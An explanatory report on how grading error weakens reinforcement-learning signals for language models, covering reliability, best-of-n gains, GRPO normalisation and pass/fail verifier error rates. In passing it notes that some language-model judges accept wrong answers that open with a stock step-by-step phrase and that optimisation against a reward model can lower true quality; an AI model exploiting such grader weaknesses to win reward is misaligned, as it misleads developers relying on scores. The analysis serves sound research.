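# How grading error weakens the training signal, and how to measure and correct the loss

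## Scores, true quality and grading error

In reinforcement learning as developers now apply it to language models, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people would prefer), or another language model acting as judge. All of these graders make mistakes, and because training uses only the scores, it reinforces an answer with an undeserved high score as much as a good answer with the same score.

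Part of any gap between two scores is a real difference in quality, and part is grading error. Only the real difference can make the model better. Psychologists worked out how to separate the two more than a century ago, for mental tests and school marks, and their algebra applies here almost unchanged.

### How training uses scores

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt yields different outputs on different tries. Training compares these outputs with one another, using how far each score lies above or below the others. If a grader added ten points to every score, the comparison would not change.

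The simplest way to use scores is best-of-n selection, in which a developer samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The developer can show that output to a user, or collect the top-scoring outputs for many prompts and train the model to imitate them. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that sampling more outputs can improve the best one available, but only if the reward model can separate good answers from bad.

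Policy-gradient methods use every output, including the poor ones. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model under training.) Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y. The update moves the model's parameters in the direction

average over sampled outputs of (S − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where S is the output's score and b is a baseline, typically an average score. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that raises the probability of y fastest. The factor in front of it sets the size and sign of the push: up for an output that beat the baseline, down for one that fell short. Without a baseline, and with scores that are all positive, the update would push every sampled output up, some harder than others, and the model would learn only from the differences between the pushes. As Lambert explains, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the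 prompt leaves the expected update as it was and makes individual updates less erratic.

Where should the baseline come from? Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with the critic and takes the baseline from the outputs themselves. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt (64 per question, in that paper's own training run), scores them, and computes for each a normalised advantage:

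advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

This number replaces (S − b) in an update that also limits how much one batch can change the model. All the outputs in a group answer the same question, so an easy question gives no output an advantage over the others.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, illustrates the idea with four attempts at a mathematics problem that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the fourth answer is correct but the checker fails it by mistake, the scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, which changes all four advantages, to +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then pushes the correct fourth answer down as hard as each of the two wrong ones. It also pushes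 the wrong answers down less than it should and the first answer up more than it should. If the checker mistakenly failed the first answer too, all four scores would be the same and the group would provide no training signal.

That last case would also mean dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative update rule, writes the GRPO advantage with a small floor under the standard deviation to prevent this. It also notes that the estimate depends on the group size and on how the standard deviation is computed. The figures above divide the summed squares by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do when estimating variance from a sample, would change the original ±1 to ±0.87.

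### The classical model of a score

Let Q be an output's true quality: the score it would get, on the standard the developer intends, from a grader without error. Let S be the score the grader actually assigns, and call the difference E, the grading error. Then

S = Q + E

So far this is true of any grader by definition. The model adds three assumptions about E. The error averages zero, so the grader is neither generous nor harsh overall. It is independent of Q, so its distribution is the same for good and bad outputs. It is also drawn afresh for each grading, so the error in one grading doesn't help predict the error in the next. Error that meets all three conditions is called random error.

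Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a set of numbers is. When Q and E are independent, their variances add: var(S) = var(Q) + var(E). Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true quality,

λ = var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

and it runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no random error at all.

Reliability depends on both the grader and the set of outputs being graded. A grader with var(E) = 1 has a reliability of 0.8 on answers that range from dreadful to excellent, with var(Q) = 4, but only 0.2 on answers that are all about equally good, with var(Q) = 0.25. The error variance is the same in both cases. For best-of-n and GRPO, the relevant set is the group of outputs to a single prompt, because training compares those outputs.

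Nobody can observe Q directly, which might seem to make λ a purely theoretical quantity. But suppose the grader scores the same outputs twice, giving S₁ = Q + E₁ and S₂ = Q + E₂. The two sets of scores have only Q in common, so their covariance (the extent to which they rise and fall together) is var(Q). Each set has variance var(Q) + var(E). A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and here that product is simply var(Q) + var(E), so

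corr(S₁, S₂) = var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)) = λ

Two independent gradings correlate at exactly the reliability, which is why a developer can estimate λ by grading again.

The correlation between one grading and true quality comes out differently. The covariance is var(Q) once more, but one of the two standard deviations is now that of Q, which has no error in it:

corr(S, Q) = var(Q) / √(var(Q) × (var(Q) + var(E))) = √λ

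For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, √λ is larger than λ. A grader's scores therefore correlate more strongly with true quality than with a second grading by the same grader, because the second grading contains noise and true quality doesn't. If two gradings correlate at 0.5, for example, each correlates with true quality at about 0.71.

### Eight answers to one prompt

In this example, a model gives eight answers to one prompt, with var(Q) = 1 and var(E) = 1. This gives λ = 0.5, so half the variance in the scores is real and half is noise. The numbers in the table are invented to match those variances exactly. Quality and scores are in points above or below the group's mean.

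| Answer | True quality (Q) | Error (E) | Score (S) | Score on regrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 6 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| 7 | −1.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| 8 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −1.2 |

Best-of-8 selection on the original scores keeps answer 2, which is good but not the best. On the regraded scores it keeps answer 3, which came fifth the first time round. Neither grading picks answer 1. The two columns of scores correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with true quality at 0.71, as the formulas require. (Eight is a small sample, and a real group would match these figures only roughly.)

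GRPO divides the original scores by their standard deviation, which is √2, or about 1.41. Answer 5 is slightly worse than average but gets an advantage of +0.99, and Answer 3 is better than average but gets −0.42. With an error-free grader, their advantages would have been −0.2 and +0.5, so training pushes two of the eight answers in the wrong direction. The group still carries information, because the three worst answers all get negative advantages and the two best get positive ones.

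### Where the model comes from

Classical test theory splits an observed score into a true score and an error score, and uses parallel tests to measure reliability. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, credits Spearman's 1904 paper "The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things" (*American Journal of Psychology*) with the founding statements of both ideas.

Before Spearman, psychologists kept finding low correlations, such as those between simple mental tests and ratings of intelligence. By Revelle's account, Spearman concluded from his own small studies that the weak correlations reflected poor measurement more than any weakness in the underlying relationship. If the errors in two measurements are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they leave the covariance unchanged on average but increase both variances. This lowers the correlation, which is the covariance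 divided by the square root of the product of the variances. The observed correlation therefore equals the true one multiplied by √(λ₁λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. For example, a true correlation of 0.8 between two traits, each measured with reliability 0.5, is observed as 0.4. This shrinking is called attenuation, and dividing the observed correlation by √(λ₁λ₂) corrects it. Biologists still use Spearman's correction. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, applies it by estimating each reliability from the correlation between replicate measurements.

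Not everyone accepted the formula at first. According to Spearman (1910), the statistician Udny Yule put it beyond dispute with a much simpler proof. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives the argument in a few lines and notes that adding observations does not by itself close the gap between observed and true correlation. By then the critics had moved to a narrower and better objection. They accepted the formula for errors that are truly "accidental" but doubted that errors in psychology are. A person who sits a test twice has had practice, or is tired, so the second sitting may measure something slightly different from the first. An algebraic proof cannot settle this objection, because it concerns the formula's assumptions.

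The same effect occurs in regression, where statisticians call it errors in variables. When a straight line is used to predict an outcome from a measured quantity, noise in that predictor flattens the line. Under the classical assumptions, it multiplies the slope by λ. Noise in the outcome scatters the points but leaves the slope right on average. For example, a single blood-pressure reading is a noisy measure of a patient's long-term blood pressure, so disease risk appears to rise less steeply with the reading than it does with long-term blood pressure. A training score is a noisy measure of true quality in much the same way.

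### The errors real graders make

The 1910 objection also applies to automatic graders, although practice and fatigue are not usually the problem. The classical assumptions fit some graders well and others badly.

They suit a language-model judge fairly well when the judge samples its verdict. It may give an essay 7 out of 10 on one run and 5 on the next, with nothing changed. Grading the essay many times and averaging the scores would remove most of that error.

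A rule-based answer checker, by contrast, repeats the same mistakes each time it runs, so running it again does not help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. Such mistakes can be common. The paper cites an analysis of one mathematics training set in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. That figure is a share of the rejections and does not determine what share of correct answers the checker rejects.

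A test suite can also pass a faulty program. If no test exercises the line with the bug, the program passes on every run. Persistent error is error that recurs whenever the grader scores the same output, or the same kind of output, and regrading cannot detect it. Two runs of a deterministic checker correlate at 1, which would suggest perfect reliability, even though the second run repeats every mistake in the first. Language-model judges also make persistent errors. Cai and colleagues report, from earlier work, that some judges accept between 35% and 66.8% of incorrect answers when the answer opens with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

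Pass/fail verdicts also break the assumption that error is independent of quality, even when the mistakes are random. A correct answer has a quality of 1, so its error can only be 0 or −1, while a wrong answer has a quality of 0, so its error can only be 0 or +1. The error thus tends to be negative where quality is high and positive where it is low. Cai and colleagues therefore describe a pass/fail grader by the probability that it passes a wrong answer and the probability that it fails a right one, rather than by a single error variance.

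## Which differences shrink, and by how much

If a grader's errors are purely random, as we assume for now, the loss of training signal can be calculated exactly, but it depends on what one measures. Random error leaves some differences between good and bad outputs unchanged, shrinks some by a factor of √λ, and shrinks others by a factor of λ. Working out why noise flattens a regression line only when it is in the predictor helps show which factor applies.

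### Noise in the predictor and noise in the outcome

Suppose better answers save their readers more time, and the minutes saved, Y, rise in a straight line with true quality:

Y = a + βQ + U

Here β is the number of minutes saved per point of quality. U is everything else that affects the time. It averages zero and is independent of Q and of grading error. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. A developer who could see Q would therefore get cov(Q, Y) / var(Q) = β var(Q) / var(Q) = β.

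The developer sees only S, so S takes Q's place as the predictor. The covariance doesn't change, because E is unrelated to both Q and U:

cov(S, Y) = cov(Q + E, a + βQ + U) = β var(Q)

The variance underneath it does change, from var(Q) to var(Q) + var(E). The fitted slope is therefore

β var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)) = λβ

If an extra point of quality really saves 10 minutes and λ is 0.5, the fitted line rises by only 5 minutes per point. On a scatter plot, the errors shift points left and right, which makes the cloud wider but no taller and flattens the line through it.

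Now suppose the grader is perfect but the stopwatch is inaccurate, so that the recorded time is Y + V, where V is random error. The covariance of Q with Y + V is still β var(Q), and the variance of the predictor is still var(Q), so the slope is still β. The points move up and down instead of sideways, and at each level of quality these errors average out. The developer needs more data to estimate the slope precisely, but will get the right slope.

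More data does not correct for noise in the predictor, because λ does not depend on sample size. A larger sample only brings the estimate closer to λβ, which is the wrong slope. When the standard deviation of the error is a tenth of that of the true values, λ is 0.99 and the slope barely changes. At a third, λ is 0.9, and when the two are equal, it is 0.5. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) uses the derivation of λ to explain why models that infer the properties of stars from noisy spectra put high values too low and low values too high.

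A more flexible model doesn't help either. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2026) trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy points from the line y = 2x. The network's predictions flattened along the same curve as those of an ordinary linear regression, and changing the penalty on large weights made no difference.

### Three gaps between good and bad outputs

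A score is the outcome when a developer looks at the scores of outputs whose quality is already known, and the predictor when the developer uses scores to estimate quality. The eight answers in the earlier table, where λ = 0.5, show how much this difference matters.

Answers 1 to 4 are the best four by true quality, averaging 1.65 points higher than the other four. Their scores average 1.70 points higher. Random error does not systematically change this mean gap between outputs known to be good and outputs known to be bad, because the errors average zero in both sets. The 0.05 difference here is due to chance in a small sample. With pass/fail verdicts, however, random error does shrink the mean gap.

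The same gap is smaller when measured in standard deviations. Since var(S) = var(Q)/λ, the standard deviation of the scores is sd(Q)/√λ, which is larger than sd(Q). The gap itself is unchanged, so in standard deviations it is √λ times as large for scores as for true quality. The four good answers lead by 1.65 standard deviations of true quality but by only 1.20 standard deviations of score. Any method that rescales scores by their spread uses this smaller gap.

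A developer who cannot see true quality has to sort the answers by score. The top four are then answers 1, 2, 4 and 5, which lead the rest by 2.70 points of score and by only 1.30 points of true quality. The score is now the predictor and true quality the outcome, so the line has slope λ:

expected Q = mean + λ × (S − mean)

Sorting answers by score sorts them partly by grading error. The errors average +0.70 in the top four answers and −0.70 in the bottom four. If we split them by true quality instead, the errors in each half average close to zero.

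| How the eight answers are split | Gap in true quality | Gap in score | What theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By true quality, in points | 1.65 | 1.70 | the gaps are equal |
| By true quality, in standard deviations | 1.65 | 1.20 | score gap = √λ × true gap |
| By score, in points | 1.30 | 2.70 | true gap = λ × score gap |

### What best-of-n gains

Best-of-n selection ranks samples by score, so its gain depends on λ. If true quality and error are both normally distributed, calculating the expected gain takes four steps.

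1. Measure each score in standard deviations from the mean. The n scores are then n draws from a standard normal distribution. Call the expected value of the largest one i. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen.
2. In points, the winner's score therefore lies i × sd(S) above the average score.
3. Only a fraction λ of that lead is true quality, so the true gain is λ × i × sd(S).
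4. Replace sd(S) with sd(Q)/√λ, and the true gain becomes **i × √λ × sd(Q)**.

With λ = 0.5, best-of-8 has an expected gain of 1.42 × 0.71 = 1.01 standard deviations of true quality, compared with 1.42 for an error-free grader. An error-free grader would gain slightly more (1.03) from only four outputs. To gain 1.42 with the noisy grader, the developer would have to sample 28 outputs. The table gives the expected gain for other cases in the same units.

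| Reliability (λ) | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The factor √λ is the correlation between score and true quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes this correlation as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal.

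Breeders of plants and animals have used this arithmetic for generations, under the name of the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

Heritability here is the share of the variance in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their offspring, and the selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. Suppose a flock averages 4 kg of wool per sheep, the farmer breeds from sheep that average 5 kg, and heritability is 0.4. The lambs will grow up to average about 4.4 kg. The other 0.6 kg of the parents' lead came from good pasture and luck, which lambs don't inherit.

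For a normally distributed trait, the selection differential is i times the trait's standard deviation. The textbook chapter *Selection Response* therefore writes the response as i × heritability × the trait's standard deviation, which matches λ × i × sd(S) above. A livestock text, *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response*, multiplies selection intensity by accuracy and by the genetic standard deviation, then divides by generation length to get progress per year. Its accuracy term is the correlation between an animal's estimated and true breeding values, so the product is i × √λ × sd(Q) in the notation used here.

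Unlike the breeder's response, which appears in the next generation, the gain from best-of-n is already present in the output that the developer keeps. If the developer then trains the model to imitate such outputs, the model may reproduce all or only part of that gain.

### Why winning scores overstate the gain

In the running example, the winner's score is 1.42 × 1.41 = 2.01 above average, in units of sd(Q), and its true quality is 1.01 above average, so half of the apparent gain is error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) shows that, for normal noise, the ratio of true gain to score gain is var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)), which is λ. This ratio does not depend on n, because sampling more outputs raises the winner's true quality and its error in the same proportion.

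A worse grader appears to produce larger gains, because the apparent gain is i × sd(Q)/√λ, which grows as λ falls. At λ = 0.2, the highest-scoring of eight outputs beats the average by 3.18 in score but by only 0.64 in true quality. A developer who compared two graders by the scores of the outputs they picked would therefore choose the noisier one.

Grading the winner again removes the overstatement, because the new error did not affect which answer won and averages zero. Answer 2 won with an original score of 1.6. It scored 0.9 on regrading, and its true quality is 1.1.

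The other remedy is to shrink the score toward the mean. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats this overstatement as the mildest form of Goodhart's law ("regressional Goodhart"), describes replacing a measurement with a Bayes estimate, the expected true value given what one has observed. Under normal error, that means multiplying the score's distance from the mean by λ. This corrects the overstatement, but if every output has the same λ, the ranking doesn't change, so the same output wins and the developer's actual gain is no larger.

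*Embedded Agency* also has an example in which a Bayes estimate does improve the choice. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. Anyone who knows this can infer that a score of 10.7 means a quality of 0.7 and a score of −8.9 means a quality of 1.1, so picking the best of 8 by these estimates gains almost the full 1.42. Picking by raw score still gains about 0.97, because it selects the best of the roughly four outputs that got +10. Both gains are far above the 0.14 that the formula predicts from λ = 1/101, so λ alone is a poor guide to the gain when errors are this far from normal.

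Large errors in the tails cause the opposite problem. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how best-of-n behaves as n grows when true quality has an upper limit. With normal error, the winner's quality climbs towards the limit. With Laplace error, which has fatter tails, it levels off below the limit. With still heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the quality of an average output, because the top score almost certainly comes from a rare, enormous error. It can fall further if error is larger for worse outputs. In simulations with up to 512 outputs, the winner's quality rose and then fell under each of the four heaviest-tailed error distributions. On real pools of answers scored by learned reward models, Gui and colleagues found such declines rarely, and only in code generation. The formula for the gain is therefore safer for eight outputs than for several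 hundred.

Experiments with reward models point to the same limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the rule that expected true quality moves λ points for each point of score, and notes that if random normal error were the only problem, true quality could never fall as the score rose. In the paper's experiments, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the true standard, and the gold score did fall after enough optimisation against a second reward model. The paper attributes most of that fall to outputs unlike any in the second model's training data. By its analysis, retraining that model on fresh feedback during the run would reduce this kind of damage but not the loss from random error.

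### Why the plain policy gradient behaves differently

The plain policy gradient does not sort outputs by score. Its update averages (S − b) × ∇ log π over the sampled outputs, and substituting S = Q + E splits that into two parts:

(Q − b) × ∇ log π + E × ∇ log π

The part on the left is the update that an error-free grader would give. The part on the right averages zero, because for any given output the error is as likely to help as to hurt, whatever ∇ log π happens to be. The score is the outcome here. The update measures how scores vary with what the model writes, and noise in an outcome leaves a slope unbiased. So the expected update under a grader with λ = 0.2 is the same as under a perfect one. (Practical versions also limit how far one batch can move the model, and since that limit depends on the sign of the advantage, the result is exact only for the plain version.)

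The noise goes into the variance of the update. A proof in *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, shows that random error with variance var(E) adds at least var(E)/n times the average squared length of ∇ log π to the variance of an update based on n outputs. From this the paper derives a ceiling on the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the length of the expected update over the typical size of its random deviation:

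signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √n × sd(S) / sd(E)

This ceiling is looser than it needs to be because the spread of the scores includes the error, which keeps the ceiling at or above √n even for a grader that assigns scores at random. But the error does not affect the expected update, so the same proof works with sd(Q) in the numerator. The tighter ceiling is √n × sd(Q)/sd(E), or √(nλ/(1 − λ)). For eight outputs, it is 2.8 at λ = 0.5, 1.4 at λ = 0.2, and zero for random scores. The true ratio can be far lower, since sampling the outputs also adds noise.

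If ∇ log π is about as large for good outputs as for bad ones, the variance of an update is roughly proportional to var(S), which is var(Q)/λ. Matching the precision of an error-free grader then takes about 1/λ times as many outputs, or twice as many at λ = 0.5. Without the additional outputs, the extra noise makes the model drift at random. *RAGEN-2* shows that under updates of pure noise, the expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. The distance therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady signal moves the model in proportion to the number of steps. Over a long run with small steps, the effect of the signal can exceed that of the noise.

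Running best-of-n on more prompts does not reduce the loss. At λ = 0.5, the average gain from eight outputs is still 1.01, even over a million prompts.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Subtracting the group's mean score, as GRPO does, causes no harm here. Dividing by the group's standard deviation brings back a factor of √λ, because random error inflates the divisor. In a large group, an output's expected advantage is

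(Q − mean) / sd(S) = √λ × (Q − mean) / sd(Q)

At λ = 0.5, a noisy grader gives each output, on average, about 71% of the advantage that an error-free grader would give it. In small groups the divisor also varies unpredictably, and a large grading error on one output can shrink the advantages of all the others.

The shrinkage matters mainly because λ varies with the spread of the answers. If λ were the same for every prompt, a larger learning rate would cancel it. The grader in the earlier example, with an error variance of 1, had a reliability of 0.8 on widely differing answers and 0.2 on similar ones. If the widely differing answers are to prompt A and the similar ones are to prompt B, GRPO divides A's scores by 2.24 and B's by 1.12. An error of one point therefore moves the model twice as far on B as on A, even though four-fifths of the variance in B's scores is noise.

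According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), the division makes training more stable by stopping high-variance prompts from dominating the update. The paper also describes Dr.GRPO, a variant that keeps the group mean as baseline but drops the division. In the running example, Dr.GRPO's expected update has no √λ factor, and neither does that of the plain policy gradient.

With learned reward models, dropping the division can help a good deal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) splits the reward into true utility plus noise, as this report does, and concludes that the division scales tiny differences up to full size when rewards are noisy and close together. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model that gives continuous scores. Without the division, the GRPO-trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark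 judged by a language model, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. With the paper's own training method, which also rewards diversity, dropping the division raised the AlpacaEval result by 3.5 points and lowered the Arena-Hard result by 0.9. On mathematics problems graded by a deterministic checker, which has no random error, the division made little difference.

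All of this fits the √λ account but is not a clean test, because dropping the division also changes the overall size of the updates and the weight of each prompt. Either change could affect the results even without noise.

A developer can't tell from the divisor alone how much of it is noise. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, makes this point about language-model judges by separating the spread of scores within a group into stable differences among the answers and variation that appears when the judge scores the same answer again. The same ambiguity affects a method tested in *RAGEN-2* that trains only on the prompts whose scores vary most. Those prompts also have the highest λ if the error variance is the same for every prompt, but if some prompts are harder to grade, the method may keep the ones with the noisiest scores.

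### Small true differences

Random error does the most damage when outputs are close in quality. Suppose one answer is truly 0.2 points better than another, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the scores then averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the errors are normally distributed, the better answer scores higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

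Two answers picked at random usually differ by more than that. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* gives a formula for how often a noisy scorer ranks a random pair correctly, which gives 75% at λ = 0.5. A grader can therefore be fairly accurate on average and still be nearly useless for pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart.

Grading each answer repeatedly and averaging the grades does work, but it takes many gradings. With m gradings of each answer, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/m). For the true gap of 0.2 to be twice the standard error, √(2/m) has to be 0.1, so m has to be 200. The developer therefore needs 400 gradings to compare one pair, and the averages are still in the wrong order about 2% of the time. To compare answers with a gap of 0.1 with the same reliability, the developer would need 800 gradings of each.

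Training doesn't have to determine which answer in each pair is better. If the 0.2-point difference comes from a habit that appears in many answers, such as checking the units at the end of a calculation, the policy gradient combines the evidence from all of them, so each answer needs to be graded only once. The answers also differ in other ways, which adds noise. If these other differences contribute a variance of 1, separating the habit's effect from zero by two standard errors takes about 400 answers with the habit and 400 without.

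Grading error reduces the gain from selection more when outputs are more alike. In the running example, halving the spread of true quality, so that sd(Q) is 0.5, would also halve the gain from best-of-8 with an error-free grader, from 1.42 points to 0.71. With the noisy grader, whose error is unchanged, the gain falls by more than two-thirds, from 1.01 points to 0.32, because λ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If training makes a model's answers more uniform, the same grader therefore becomes less useful for choosing among them.

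### When scores are already averages

Everything so far assumes that the score equals true quality plus an independent error. Some scores work the other way round. In a study of air pollution, researchers may give every resident of a district the district's average exposure. Individual exposures scatter around that average, so the true value is the recorded value plus an independent deviation:

Q = S + D, with D independent of S

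Statisticians call this Berkson error, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. A reward model behaves this way if it can't distinguish between certain outputs and scores them all at the average quality of their kind.

With Berkson error, the covariance of S and Q is var(S), so a regression of true quality on score has a slope of var(S)/var(S) = 1, and there is no attenuation. On average, an output that scores two points above another is two points better, and the winner of a best-of-n selection is as good as its score. The gain from selection is still smaller than with an error-free grader, because the scores miss part of the variation in quality. With var(Q) = 1 and var(S) = 0.5, best-of-8 gains 1.01, the same as in the running example, but the winner's score is also 1.01 above the average output's, compared with 2.01 in that example.

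This kind of error shrinks the mean score gap between a given good output and a given bad one, which classical error leaves unchanged. Good outputs get marked down towards the average of their kind and bad ones get marked up, so a regression of score S on true quality Q has a slope of var(S)/var(Q), which is 0.5 here.

The flattened predictions in Ting's analysis are an example. A regression of the true values on the predictions has a slope of exactly 1, which is the slope that matters to someone who has to choose using only the predictions. The predictions look biased when plotted against the true values because the slope is then λ.

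Much the same holds for a reward model fitted by least squares to noisy human ratings. Because the ratings are the outcome in the regression, their random errors average out as the data grow, and the remaining error comes mostly from the model's inability to distinguish some outputs from others. Its scores can then be fair estimates of quality, at least for outputs like those in its training data. But this kind of error is worse for the policy gradient than random noise. If the reward model gives a good output and a bad one the same average score, the difference between them is missing from every update, and sampling more outputs does not recover it.

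## Pass/fail verdicts and pairwise preferences

The factors √λ and λ both assume that the error is independent of true quality. This can't be true for the many graders that give verdicts instead of numerical scores, such as a checker that passes or fails an answer or an annotator who picks the better of two answers. Wrong verdicts shrink even the raw mean gap between good and bad outputs, which random error in numerical scores doesn't change.

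### Errors that can go only one way

Let Q be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and let S be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A wrong verdict can only mark a good output down or a bad one up. If the grader fails a share FNR of the good outputs (the false-negative rate), their average error is −FNR. If it passes a share FPR of the bad ones (the false-positive rate), their average error is +FPR. So error and quality are negatively correlated, however randomly the mistakes fall:

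cov(E, Q) = −(FPR + FNR) × var(Q)

Economists face this problem in survey data. In *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, Meyer and Mittag (2014) studied records of who receives food stamps. They note that in surveys about welfare programmes, sometimes more than half of recipients fail to report the benefit. They call such misclassification "necessarily non-classical" and warn against the common belief that error in an outcome never biases a regression. That belief is correct for the inaccurate stopwatch in the previous section but wrong for a yes/no outcome.

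The size of the bias follows from the two error rates. A bad output passes with probability FPR, so that is its expected score. A good output passes with probability 1 − FNR. The difference between them is 1 − FPR − FNR, which statisticians call Youden's J, after the man who proposed it in 1950 for judging diagnostic tests. One line covers both cases:

**expected score, given the truth = FPR + J × truth**

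Cai and colleagues prove the same relation for the automatic checkers used in training. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, good outputs score 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1, so a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes J as the checker's net power to discriminate. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for one that passes bad outputs more often than good ones.

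In the plain policy gradient, the baseline removes the constant FPR, but the factor J remains. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that the expected update under Dr.GRPO, the variant without the division, is J times the update from an error-free grader. If J is the same for every prompt, a larger learning rate can restore the size of the expected update, but it also amplifies the noise.

### What the division by the standard deviation adds

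GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which grading errors change. If g is the share of a prompt's outputs that are truly good, the standard deviation in a large group is σ = √(g(1 − g)) with an error-free grader. With a faulty grader, the pass rate is m = FPR + J × g, and the standard deviation is σ̃ = √(m(1 − m)).

With a perfect grader, the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by 1/σ. Rad and colleagues show that an imperfect grader changes this gap to J/σ̃. The share of the gap that remains is therefore J × σ/σ̃, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that grading error multiplies the whole expected gradient for the prompt by this factor.

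The factor looks new, but it is the correlation between the verdict and the truth. Because the expected score rises by J when the truth goes from 0 to 1,

cov(S, Q) = J × var(Q) = Jσ²

corr(S, Q) = Jσ² / (σ × σ̃) = Jσ/σ̃

For numerical scores that correlation is √λ, and √λ is also what normalised advantages keep. So one rule covers both kinds of grader, even though a pass/fail grader violates the classical assumptions. The match extends to reliability itself. The variance of the verdicts splits into a part that comes from true quality and a part that comes from mistakes:

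σ̃² = J²σ² + g × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − g) × FPR(1 − FPR)

The share that comes from true quality is J²σ²/σ̃², the square of the factor. Two gradings with independent mistakes also correlate at this value, just as two numerical gradings correlate at λ.

Biologists and data scientists call the same quantity the Matthews correlation coefficient. B. W. Matthews introduced it to assess predictions of protein structure, and *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* explains that it is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to two yes/no variables. *Mind your prevalence!* rewrites it in terms of a test's two error rates and the prevalence of the condition, with J in the numerator. In training, prevalence corresponds to the share of good outputs, so the signal lost to grading error depends on how hard the prompt is for the model.

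### Very hard and very easy prompts

The table applies the formula to the grader with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. J is 0.7 in every row.

| Outputs truly good | Pass rate | Advantage gap, error-free grader | Advantage gap, faulty grader | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 24% | 2.50 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 45% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 66% | 2.50 | 1.48 | 0.59 |
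| 95% | 76.5% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 0.36 |

The hardest and easiest prompts lose the most signal because most of their rarer verdicts are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers to the hardest prompt in the table, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The grader passes 40 of the good answers and 95 of the bad ones. GRPO gives these 135 answers large positive advantages because passes are rare, but 70% of them are bad. On the easiest prompt, failures are rare. The grader fails 45 of the 50 bad answers and 190 of the 950 good ones, so about four in five of the answers that training pushes down hardest are good.

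The division is meant to amplify rare events, and on extreme prompts most rare events are grading errors. The advantage gap is still larger on the hardest prompt than on the middling one (2.05 against 1.41), but an error-free grader would more than double it.

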